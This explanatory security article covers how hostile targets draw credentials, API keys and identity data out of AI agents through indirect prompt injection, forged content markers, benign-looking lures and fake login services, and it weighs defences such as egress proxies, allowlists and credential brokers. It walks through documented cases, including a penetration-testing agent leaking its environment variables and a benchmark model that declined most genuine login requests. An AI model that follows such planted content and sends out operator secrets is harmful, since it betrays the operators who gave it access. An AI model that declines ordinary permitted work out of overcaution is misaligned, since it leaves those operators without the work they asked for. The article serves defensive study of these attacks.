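# How a target can extract an AI agent's session data, and how to limit what an agent sends out

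## What an agent's session holds and how a target can draw it out

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. People use agents to write software, book travel, handle email and look for security flaws in computer systems. Much of this work involves systems that the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) does not control, and the agent has to read whatever those systems return. The agent can also access the operator's passwords, keys and files, because it needs some of them to do the job.

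The target is the outside system, site or document that the agent is working on. An adversary who controls the target can shape its responses so that the agent sends out some of the operator's data. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means any transfer of data to a party who should not have it.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files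 in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Browser agents follow the same pattern. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes a cycle in which the agent observes a page, reasons about the next step, clicks or types, and receives the new state of the page.

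Appending is the important step for security. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so everything stays in until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A web page the agent fetches on its fortieth call therefore ends up in the same text as the operator's instructions and a password that a command printed on the third call. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. But the labels are themselves part of the text the model reads, so whether it follows that weighting depends on the model.

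### What is in reach

Session state is everything an agent can reach during a task, and it sits in three places. The context is the text that the model receives on each pass of the loop. The disk holds files that the agent's tools can open. The process environment is a set of named values, called environment variables, that the operating system keeps for every running program. Developers often put keys there to keep them out of source code. The model can copy anything in its context directly into an outgoing message, but it needs a tool call to read the disk or the process environment, which gives the operator another chance to intervene.

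| Item | In the context | On disk | In the process environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for the model's API (the interface through which programs call the model) | Only if a command prints it | Sometimes, in a login file | Often |
| Passwords, cloud keys and other login credentials | If the operator writes them into the task | Usually | Often |
| Other environment variables | Only if a command prints them | Sometimes, in settings files | Always |
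| Captured output of earlier commands | Yes | In saved sessions | No |
| Conversation history | Yes | In saved sessions | No |
| System prompt | Yes | Often, in a settings file | No |
| Operator's name | Often, in folder names | Yes, in folder names and settings | Often, as the account name |
| Network address | Only if a command looks it up | Sometimes, in settings | Rarely |

The disk usually holds more than the operator remembers, including the agent's own login. According to *Authentication*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent stores its login in the system's encrypted Keychain on a Mac and in a plain file on Linux. A Mac uses the same kind of file if the Keychain refuses the entry. Only the user's account may open the file, so other people on the machine can't read it, but a command that the agent runs under that account can. On a laptop, the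 agent usually runs under the user's own account.

Other files on the machine can also hold secrets. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that are commonly found in or near a code directory: local settings files with database passwords, saved passwords for code hosting, access keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, tokens for package registries, and private keys. Even read-only access to such a directory can expose credentials, according to the guide. This risk is easy to overlook because read-only access does stop an agent from damaging files, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading secrets that could then leak.

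A target can sometimes reach data from an agent's earlier sessions as well as the current one. Codex keeps its settings, login data, logs and sessions under one folder, according to OpenAI's *Environment variables*, so a command that can read the folder may also reach records of the agent's work for someone else last week.

When one program starts another, the new program normally inherits a copy of the first one's environment variables. The harness may hold an API key so that it can call the model, and a command the harness runs then receives the key too, even if it doesn't need it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) documents a case in which a penetration-testing agent's environment variables, including an API key, reached the server it was testing. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex setting that controls which variables commands inherit. It includes an automatic filter for variables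 with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, but a password stored under another name still gets through.

Leaks of the operator's identity are harder to notice than the others. In Bolin's example, the harness gives the model the path of its working folder, which contains Bolin's user name. That would be useful to a target that wants to know who is probing it, though people don't usually think of a folder path as a secret. Any server can also see the network address a connection comes from. An operator can hide the original address by relaying traffic through another machine, but an agent that looks up that address and sends it to the target would reveal it anyway.

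### Four conditions for a leak

An adversary can obtain session data through the agent only if four conditions hold: the agent receives the target's content, something induces the agent to act, the action can access the data, and a channel carries the data out.

In a hypothetical case, a security firm runs a scanner, an agent that looks for flaws in customers' websites. One customer, a furniture shop, has given the firm the password to a test account so that the scanner can examine the pages behind the login. An intruder has taken over a page of the site's old discussion forum.

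The scanner fetches the forum page, and the harness appends the page's text to the context, which meets the first condition. The intruder has written part of the page to read like a step in the scan that requires the account details. The model treats this as a legitimate part of the task and prepares a request containing the details, which meets the second condition. The third is met because the firm wrote the password into the task description, so it has been in the context from the start. If the firm had put it in an environment variable, the model would have needed one more tool call to read it. Finally, the scanner can send requests to any address on the internet, and it sends this one to a server the intruder owns.

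If any one of the four fails, the target doesn't get the password. Three of them are hard to remove entirely, because a scanner has to read pages, log in and send requests to be useful. That leaves the second, and much research has gone into training models to resist it.

Someone other than the target can also induce an agent to send out data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Alongside routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came from Claude's own user, so its source gave the model no reason for suspicion. Hostile web pages are the usual route when the target is hostile, but this case shows that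 they are not the only risk.

### How a page comes to give orders

The usual route is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the chatbot's user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches documents for the model, someone who never uses the application can put instructions for the model in those documents. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, and found that text on a web page could steer Bing's assistant even when the person viewing the page couldn't see it. The threats they listed included the theft of credentials and chat sessions,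 and an attack in which an email assistant reads a hostile message, looks up personal data and emails it out without human involvement.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the older term, prompt injection, in 2022. He named it by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C points out a limit of this analogy in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can keep commands and data apart by using parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never treats the user's text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the operator's and the adversary's.

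Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why the labels don't help more. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since only the label varied, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labeled as user text. The model's internal representation of who was speaking followed the style of the writing, and the label made almost no difference.

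That example covers one conversation with one model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. In a larger test, they made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to exfiltrate data and sorted them by how strongly the model mistook the source of the injected text. The success rate was 2% where the mistake was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. They measured the mistake before the model began writing its reply, which fits the idea that the model first mistakes who is speaking and then makes a bad decision as a result.

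### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a test that people can apply to their own setup. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison lists seventeen reported cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left rather than by making the model immune to malicious instructions.

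Willison's three capabilities match three of the four conditions for a leak. Willison leaves out the fourth, the inducement, because models cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading, and a careful operator should therefore assume that the inducement will work sooner or later. Anthropic reports that, on one prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. After 100 attempts that adapted to its defences, the figure was 5 to 6%. The first figure is reassuring for a stray hostile page, but a hostile target can try something new with every response it returns, and an agent may request hundreds of them. Willison's assumption still looks like the right one for an agent that works on systems its operator has reason to distrust.

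A version of this problem long predates language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing service. The compiler had permission to write to its system folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the service's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

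Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to keep them apart. The scanner is in the same position. It holds the password on the operator's authority, but the intruder supplies the address it sends the password to.

Hardy describes problems with several checks that could be added to the compiler, the deputy in this case. Barring it from writing in the system folder could block users who have a legitimate reason to send output there. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, including ones added later. Hardy's answer was the capability, a single token that both names a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user without permission for the billing file has no token for it to give the compiler, so the attack fails without any check on the user's intentions.

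David C extends the comparison, calling the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, a model can't be repaired the way a conventional program of this kind can, so the sensible course is to limit what it can do when confused. David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is simple, but it interferes with some jobs. For example, a scanner that loses its password on reading the first untrusted page can no longer test anything behind the login.

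### Break-ins and recited training data

A leak of this kind differs from an ordinary break-in to the agent's server, in which the adversary gets past a technical barrier with a stolen login or a software flaw. Agents are vulnerable to break-ins too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which allowed code to run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest of the three, a settings file inside a downloaded project could make the program run an attacker's command at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. The model was not involved, and a change to the startup sequence fixed the flaw.

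When a page's content leads an agent to send out a password, all the software may be working as intended. The harness runs a permitted tool call generated by the model, using valid credentials. Anthropic notes that the log contains only a successful, authorised call, with no sign of the theft. There may have been no intrusion for investigators to find.

A model can also reveal private text by reciting its training data. That text is stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, so anyone who uses the same model might extract it. An agent has session data only because one operator gave it access for one task. Retraining the model on cleaner data would therefore not help the furniture shop, but changing the test account's password would make the stolen copy useless.

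### Where a control can act

An operator can defend an agent at three points: what it reads, what it holds and what it sends. Anthropic divides its own defences into those for external content, the model and the environment in which the agent runs. Its "environment" category covers both what the agent holds and what it sends, which are worth separating because their defences fail in different ways.

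Controls on reading are meant to stop hostile instructions before they take effect. The harness can run each tool result through a classifier before it enters the context. It can also mark outside text as data or, as Claude Code does, give the model a summary of search results instead of the raw pages. Developers can also train the model to disregard instructions in tool output. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but none is certain to stop it. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known hostile phrases, because attackers can rephrase them endlessly.

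Controls on what a session holds keep data out of a target's reach. Anthropic observes that if a credential never enters the agent's environment, no attacker, careless user or improvising model can exfiltrate it from there. One way to keep it out is a credential broker, a service outside the environment that attaches the secret to approved requests. A weaker control hides the secret only from the model. Browser Use, an open-source browsing agent, can put placeholders in the prompt and swap in the real values just before an action. Mudryi and colleagues still exfiltrated credentials from it and found a way around its check on web domains. A placeholder protects a password only if the software that fills it in also checks where the password is going. Some session state has to stay in the context regardless, because the model cannot work without its instructions and the results of its earlier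 commands.

Controls on sending apply to egress, which is all traffic leaving the agent's environment. Codex runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If an agent needs the network, the operator can force its traffic through an egress proxy, a program that can refuse or alter each request, and give the proxy an allowlist, which names the only destinations permitted. These controls work even after the page has deceived the model. However, according to Anthropic's deployment guide, the agent can still send data to any domain on the allowlist, and an agent that works on an outside system needs that system on the list. If the allowlist names only the furniture shop's site, the scanner cannot reach the intruder's server, but it can still post the password to the shop's forum, where the intruder can read it.

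## A penetration-testing agent that sent its environment variables to the server it was testing

In a penetration test, security testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. The Spanish company Alias Robotics develops CAI, an open-source framework for running agents that do this work. Oracle's Per Mannermaa Rynning discovered that a web server could hijack a CAI agent that was testing it, and reported the problem to Alias Robotics. In August 2025, Rynning and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics published a set of these attacks and defences against them in *Cybersecurity AI*.

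Most of the attacks try to gain control of the operator's machine. In one demonstration, the agent instead leaks its environment variables to the server it is testing.

### From an ordinary response to a leaked key

The detailed walk-through covers an attempt to gain control, but the leak relies on the same deception. The operator gives the agent an address and asks it to check the server for flaws and exploit any it finds. The agent first requests only the headers, a few lines of technical information that accompany a web page. The headers look like a simple web server's, so the agent investigates further. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think this harmless start builds trust, though they report no comparison with attacks that skip it.

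The agent then fetches the whole page. Part of it imitates a system notice announcing a security flaw, and includes a command for any agent whose user has asked it to exploit flaws, as this agent's user has. The command is encoded, meaning it has been rewritten in other characters by a reversible rule.

The agent reports that it has found a vulnerability and decodes the command to see what it does. That is reasonable, since testers come across encoded commands and decoding one is harmless. The decoded command would connect the operator's machine to the server and give the server control of it. A human tester would probably realise at this point that the page was a trap. The agent treats the command as the next step of the test and prepares to run it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning stopped it there, less than 20 seconds after its first request.

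In the leak demonstration, the page again displayed a notice of a flaw, and the agent responded by submitting a form to the server. Testers routinely do this to see how a site handles odd input, but this input contained an expression that the shell, the program that runs typed commands, replaces with a list of all the environment variables. The server received about 3,000 characters of that list, including an API key for Alias Robotics' own model.

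The shell inserted the values from the process environment when it ran the command, so the key reached the server without entering the model's context. A filter that searched the model's output for known keys would have found nothing. The furniture shop's scanner would have needed separate tool calls to read a variable and to send it, but here a single call did both, so the operator had no chance to intervene between the two steps.

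The other variables showed the server's owner that the visitor was CAI's bug-bounty agent, that it was running in a remote container (an isolated environment for programs), and which code editor the operator had installed. *StealthBench* (2026), a benchmark of offensive security agents' discretion, counts it as a failure when an agent puts secrets in tool arguments that go to the target or leaves identifying information in the target's records.

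One hostile server could collect keys from every CAI user whose agent visits it, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning put the number of CAI users in the thousands. Other researchers have built decoy servers designed to attack the agents that attack them. Agents outside security testing can face the same deception. *CARI* (2026) includes a test case for coding agents in which the program under test returns an error message that presents sending the model's API key as a missing setup step.

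### Why the markers failed

CAI already wrapped server responses in markers with an instruction to treat the contents as data, but the agent still followed the page's instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suggest that the model took the markers as a sign that the contents were trustworthy, which would mean the markers helped the attacker.

That may be right, but they don't compare runs with and without the markers, which may have had little effect. Ye and colleagues' experiments point towards this simpler explanation. They found that the style of a passage did far more than its label to determine who the model took to be speaking, so a model is more likely to mistake a page for a system notice if the page is written like one.

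The page in the leak demonstration also opened with an imitation of the closing marker, so the rest of its text appeared to come from outside the server's response. A server can forge the markers because they are ordinary text. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in STRIX, another penetration-testing agent. STRIX separates tool results from the conversation by matching text, so a crafted result can break out and reach the model as if the user had written it. A harness can prevent such forgery by using the structured message format that model providers offer, though the model may still follow instructions in text that is correctly labeled as a tool result.

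Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning trace the whole problem to attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different parts of its context. Their argument rests on the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers (these keys are unrelated to API keys). Q, K and V contain these lists for all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of each key. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens in its context, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much of each token's value the model takes in. The formula has no term for whether a token came from the operator or the target, so text from a hostile page can affect the output as strongly as the operator's instructions.

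This shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee a separation between instructions and data, but a model could still learn one. Training shapes the queries, keys and values, and it can teach a model to give less weight to commands in tool output. Pasquini and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that plain prompt injection had become mostly ineffective against modern models and defences. They give no figures for this, but if they are right, training can considerably reduce the flaw that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call inherent.

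### What the 91.4% counts

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested 14 variants of the attack 10 times each. Before they added new guardrails, 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. They also report a 100% success rate, meaning that every variant worked at least once.

| How the page delivers its command | Variants | Successful attempts | Time to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2 | 20 of 20 | Under 10 seconds |
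| In encoded form | 4 | 39 of 40 | Under 20 seconds |
| In pieces that the shell puts together | 2 | 19 of 20 | Under 18 seconds |
| Through a script that the agent writes and then runs | 2 | 18 of 20 | Under 30 seconds |
| In look-alike characters | 2 | 17 of 20 | Under 25 seconds |
| Through a Python program | 1 | 8 of 10 | Under 22 seconds |
| In code comments or documentation | 1 | 7 of 10 | Under 15 seconds |

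The direct attacks worked every time, and most of the disguised ones did slightly worse. A disguise is meant to get an attack past a filter, and when there is no filter, it mainly adds steps that the model can get wrong.

The 91.4% figure covers variants that mostly sought control of the machine, and there is no separate figure for how often CAI leaked its environment variables. The leak seems to belong with the direct attacks, but that is a guess based on the category's description, which mentions environment variables. Control of the machine would be worse in any case, because an adversary who had it could read the variables and everything else open to the agent's account.

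The results section's label for the first set of runs, "unprotected", is also a little misleading. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning say elsewhere that CAI already had active guardrails, though every variant initially got past them.

### Testing the 0%

The new defence has four layers. The first runs the agent's commands in a container to limit the damage if an attack succeeds. The second checks fetched pages for signs of injection and labels outside content as data. The third stops the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands. The fourth inspects the model's input and the commands it outputs, and blocks web requests in which the shell would fill in environment variables.

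With all four in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The guardrails added an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds, used about 47 megabytes of memory and raised processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%. That is very little overhead for the protection they provide, if that protection carries over to other attacks.

The guardrails' perfect test score is weak evidence that they would stop other attacks. According to Alias Robotics' *Prompt Injection Mitigation for CAI*, they check for listed phrases, encoded commands and dangerous operations, and call an AI model only when needed. The listed phrases include the opening words of the original attack. A call to a language model usually takes much longer than the 12 milliseconds reported for the guardrails, so pattern matching probably did nearly all the detection in the tests. The same people chose the attacks, wrote the patterns and ran the evaluation,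 so the score shows only that the patterns recognise the attacks they were written for.

The number of attempts makes the result look stronger than it is. A pattern filter returns the same result each time it processes the same page, so ten attempts with one page amount to roughly one test. Counted that way, there were 14 independent tests, and zero successes in 14 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 19%. That estimate also assumes that new attacks would resemble the ones tested. CAI's code is public, and an adversary who knows about the filter will look for attacks that are different.

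Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge an "inherent fragility" in these defences and expect new model capabilities to create ways around them. They still call the result a complete mitigation, but that claim is justified only for the attacks they tried.

This sort of filter is also hard to use in penetration testing because real findings, like the traps, contain encoded commands, descriptions of flaws and instructions for exploiting them. A strict filter would make the agent miss some real findings. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report a false-positive rate below 0.1% but don't describe the harmless pages they used to measure it. Alias Robotics lists an allowlist for legitimate security testing among its future improvements.

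The block on outgoing requests looks more useful against leaks than the phrase lists, because it acts after the page has deceived the model. It would have stopped the request in the demonstration. But it matches a particular way of writing the request, so an agent can still send the same data in a request written differently.

### Later changes and tests

An operator who installs CAI can't assume that the guardrails are on, because Alias Robotics' documentation is inconsistent. The quickstart guide lists them as on by default, while the *Environment Variables Reference* lists them as off. The reference also recommends keeping API keys in a settings file that CAI loads into its environment variables. This is convenient, but the leak demonstration exposed a key stored in those variables.

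Human approval of commands, another common safeguard, could also be bypassed in CAI. NVD's *CVE-2026-25130 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how. CAI treated file searches as safe and ran them without asking the user, but through version 0.5.10, someone who controlled the search terms could use them to run any command. The developers have fixed the flaw.

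In April 2026 the company released a version with stronger standing instructions for the model. Alias Robotics' *CAI v1.0.4* explains that the model should treat outside content as data and get the user's explicit confirmation before acting on instructions embedded in it. Operators can relax this in an unrestricted mode. The confirmation step is new and could help, but it depends on the model recognizing an embedded instruction. In the original attack, the agent mistook one for a vulnerability. The announcement gives no test results.

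Pasquini and colleagues ran the more demanding test in June 2026. They examined 12 open-source agents for offensive security, including CAI, and assumed that the adversary controlled only the target and that any optional guardrails or isolation were turned on.

They had their targets offer a program that the agent seemed to need to finish its job, rather than relying on plain prompt injection. The program worked as described and contained no openly malicious code, but running it on files from the target gave the adversary control of the environment where the agent runs commands. The agents typically inspected the program first, found nothing alarming and ran it.

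For the large-scale runs, the researchers recreated ten of the agents in a common framework and tried three such lures with six leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The lures worked in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused to begin the penetration test, so the lures worked every time an agent started the test. A filter for hostile instructions is little help here because the lures contain none.

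Pasquini and colleagues also found that an adversary with that first foothold could reach secrets, such as model API keys, in 11 of the 12 agents. Seven agents had guardrails, but none of these could contain such an adversary. The guardrails checked the tool calls that the model requested but not what the machine did afterwards, so they did not restrict a program that was already running.

CAI was the only one of the 12 with a prompt-injection detector, and it was among those where the adversary could reach all the secrets on the operator's machine. Its container, the first of the four layers, ran with so many privileges that Pasquini and colleagues found several ways out of it. All four researchers work at Cracken, which sells its own AI security-testing product, so they had some interest in finding faults in other tools. But they describe their methods in detail, and the faults they found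 are mostly familiar mistakes in how the developers set up the containers.

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) gives a general reason for results like these. Developers designed most guardrails for chatbots and assumed that a person supervises the exchange, the input comes from a trusted source and the output is only text. But a penetration-testing agent works alone for many steps, reads input from an adversary and turns the model's output into commands.

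Pasquini and colleagues propose assuming that the adversary will take over the environment where commands run, and keeping everything valuable out of it. They found that this environment doesn't need any secrets. The part of the harness that calls the model can hold the API keys and make the calls that require them. An egress proxy outside the environment limits where the environment can send traffic.

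### When the target is a permitted destination

In the CAI demonstration, the key went to the same address and port as the rest of the test traffic, so even an allowlist containing only the target would have let it through.

For most agents, an allowlist helps by blocking the adversary's own server, which can be separate from the source of the planted instructions. It can't stop a leak to a hostile target in a penetration test, because the agent must be able to reach the target to do its job. The allowlist is still worth having because it keeps the agent from attacking outsiders or sending them data. Products for ordinary office work have a related weakness when a trusted service on the list also accepts uploads from strangers.

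The operator could allow only requests that fetch pages and refuse those that submit data. This would have blocked the form in the demonstration, but it would also keep the agent from testing forms, which are a common place to find flaws. The agent could also still send data out, because a request for a page can carry data in its address.

PortSwigger, which makes the web-testing tool Burp Suite, offers training labs from 2026 that show how this can happen even when the site's owner is honest. In one lab, *Exploiting AI agents to exfiltrate sensitive information*, an AI scanner audits a blog while logged in as one of its users. That user's API key appears on a private account page. The student, playing the attacker, has an ordinary account on the blog and can post comments.

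The student posts a comment that looks like a report of a security problem and says the way to verify the problem is to publish a key. When the scanner next examines the blog, it reads the comment, gets the key and posts it as a new comment, where the student can copy it. The lab uses a live language model, and PortSwigger warns that the student may have to rephrase the comment or repeat the scan. PortSwigger gives no success rate, so the lab illustrates the attack but doesn't show how often it would work.

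In this lab, the key moves from a page that one user can see to a page on the same site that everyone can see. No control on destinations could detect that, because the key never leaves the site. Whether the key is exposed depends on who can read each page, which the blog's own software decides.

PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, the guide that accompanies the labs, therefore recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker can influence the scanner's reasoning. The scanner should have only the permissions the current test requires, and it should log in through a dedicated test account without administrator privileges. The application itself should enforce the limits on what that account can do. Restricting permissions also helps prevent harm other than data leaks. In another PortSwigger lab, *Exploiting AI agents to perform destructive actions*, the student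 gets the logged-in scanner to delete a user.

This advice works best for credentials that belong to the target. If a test account's password leaks, the adversary gets an account with little in it, and the operator can delete the account after the test. The advice works less well for the operator's own credentials. CAI's key was within reach only because the agent's commands inherited it, and none of them needed it.

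Data that has to stay in the model's context is harder to protect, because a target that deceives the model can still request it. An operator can at least start each test in a fresh session, so that a hostile target can't collect what the agent found on someone else's system. In RedAmon, one of the 12 agents that Pasquini and colleagues examined, an adversary could use a single compromised environment to retrieve the stored conversations of every user on the platform, including the names of other targets and any passwords that users had typed into the chat.

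## A fake login service that collects the credentials an agent was given

In June 2026, the security researcher Markus Vervier described an attack on penetration-testing agents. The attacker leaves the address of a fake login service where an agent will find it, and the agent logs in with the password its operator supplied for the test. The attack needs no command, whereas the page that deceived the CAI agent posed as a system notice and supplied one.

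### Logging in through another site

Many applications use single sign-on, in which a separate service, the identity provider, checks passwords for them. Suppose the furniture shop works this way. A user who clicks the login button on the shop's site is sent to the provider's page, which has a different web address, and types the password there. If the password is correct, the provider sends the browser back to the shop with a short-lived code. The shop exchanges the code for a token that confirms who the user is, and never receives the password.

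Logging in through a separate service protects the password from the shop, but it also makes it normal to start on one site and type a password into another. A scanner restricted to the shop's site couldn't test anything behind the login. Aikido, which sells penetration-testing agents, advertises that they follow single sign-on and redirects.

### The planted address

In *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters*, the slides for a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, Vervier (2026) imagines a company that keeps its application's code in a public repository where anyone can report a problem. The company also runs an agent that continually tests a private copy of the application before each release. The attacker posts a report about trouble with the login service and includes the fake service's address. A support ticket or a user's profile page would also work.

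The agent reads the report while gathering information about its target. A login service not mentioned before looks promising, because forgotten services are often badly protected. The agent visits the address, finds what looks like a working identity provider and tries the credentials it was given. The fake service records them and returns a plausible error, which encourages the agent to try others. According to the abstract of the TROOPERS talk *Counteroffensive AI* (2026), the service can collect passwords, one-time codes, access tokens and client secrets (the credentials an application uses to identify itself to its provider).

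The attacker doesn't have to know which companies use such agents. The abstract proposes planting references for 10,000 targets once and collecting credentials over the following months, with an identifier in each address to show which target the credentials came from. With so little effort per target, the attack could be worthwhile even if it rarely worked.

The slides give no success rate, so how often the attack works is unknown. According to the abstract, the talk would include a live demonstration and a summary of what Vervier had told vendors. According to the slides, the tools would be released within days, but there appears to be no public documentation for them and no published reply from a vendor. Vervier runs a security company and develops tools for breaking AI defences, so some enthusiasm for the attack is to be expected.

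### Is it prompt injection?

Vervier says a fake login service isn't prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't manipulate the prompt. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) similarly distinguishes indirect prompt injection from "agent phishing", in which a believable request arrives through an ordinary channel and the agent acts before checking who sent it. But *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term indirect prompt injection to a pop-up that presents login as a necessary step, because planted text steers the agent.

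If injection means planting instructions, Vervier is right that the report in the repository isn't injection. The report contains a false claim about where people log in, and the agent decides for itself what to do about it. Some of the other bait in Vervier's toolkit is harder to classify. For example, an announcement that a company is moving to a new login service is also an instruction to use that service.

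The attack's name matters mainly because it suggests a defence. A filter that looks for instructions won't find any in an address. Marking the report as data doesn't help either, because the agent already treats it that way, as evidence about the target. Even a model that ignored every command in tool output could still believe a false statement there. But restricting where the password can go works the same way whatever the attack is called.

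### How often agents log in to false sites

The closest measurements come from agents that do office work and browse the web. Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages, added a login pop-up to each and gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on them. Browser Use agents running on four different models followed the false login link in 93% of cases on average and entered private information in 86%. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the attacker controlled the whole page. Vervier's attacker controls only a comment, so these figures probably overstate how well that attack would work.

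*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including several from 2026. When a user gave the agent a false site's address and asked it to log in, the models submitted private data in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. When the agent was sorting an inbox and nobody had asked it to log in, every model still leaked data sometimes, though Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 1.8% of cases. Opus 4.8 also failed to act on 88.3% of the genuine requests in that setting, so much of its safety came from inaction. A penetration-testing agent falls between the two settings because nobody tells it to use the false address, but its job is to find logins and try them.

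After logging in to a fake site, agents also tended to fill in a second page asking for identity and financial details. This fits Vervier's expectation that an agent will respond to an error by offering more credentials.

An agent that can recognise a fake site may still give it credentials. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 typed a real password into a fake Microsoft login page and only then explained that the address was a lookalike.

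### The fixes Vervier rejects

Vervier considers four fixes and rejects them all, calling the problem architectural.

The first is a list of permitted identity providers. Vervier objects that it breaks logins through custom and internal providers. That is a good objection to one list that a vendor writes for all its customers, but a customer can write a list for a single test. In *Create a penetration test*, part of the instructions for Amazon's own testing agent, AWS asks the operator to name outside services that the agent needs for login but must not attack. AWS says the network blocks requests to any other address. If the block works as described, the agent can't reach Vervier's false provider.

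Such controls can have flaws. AWS makes customers prove they own a site before its AI pentester tests it. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that Richard Fan got around this check by manipulating DNS records, which translate site names into network addresses. IANS recommends having software outside the model check ownership again before every action.

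Another option is to let the agent log in only at a provider that the application itself has redirected it to. This check would reject the address in the repository. Vervier replies that it would also reject undocumented services, which a thorough tester would want to examine. But the agent could still examine an undocumented service without giving it a real password. A more serious weakness is that an adversary who controls the application can redirect the agent to a false provider.

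Vervier also rejects a third fix, a better prompt, because no wording lets an agent verify who owns an address. Ahmed and colleagues' results support this, with one important exception. The table shows how often each model leaked credentials when a user asked it to log in to a fake site.

| Model | No guidance | General safety advice | Official address supplied, with an instruction to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
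| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 75.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 88.5% | 71.9% |

General advice to be careful did little, but supplying the official address helped a great deal, and most models also completed more genuine logins. One in eight of the fake sites used the correct domain name over an unencrypted connection, and Ahmed and colleagues found that these sites succeeded even when models were told to compare addresses. These sites could account for nearly all the remaining leaks from the two Claude models. Vervier's fake provider has a different name, so the Claude models might well catch it if someone has told them the correct one.

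More detailed advice can work better. Meller gave eight models a 1,200-word guide that included how to read a web address, and the number of critical failures fell from 287 to 10. Meller's employer, 1Password, sells password managers, but it has published the test and the guide. Knowing how to read an address helps when the false one imitates a familiar name, but is less useful when the agent has never seen the genuine address.

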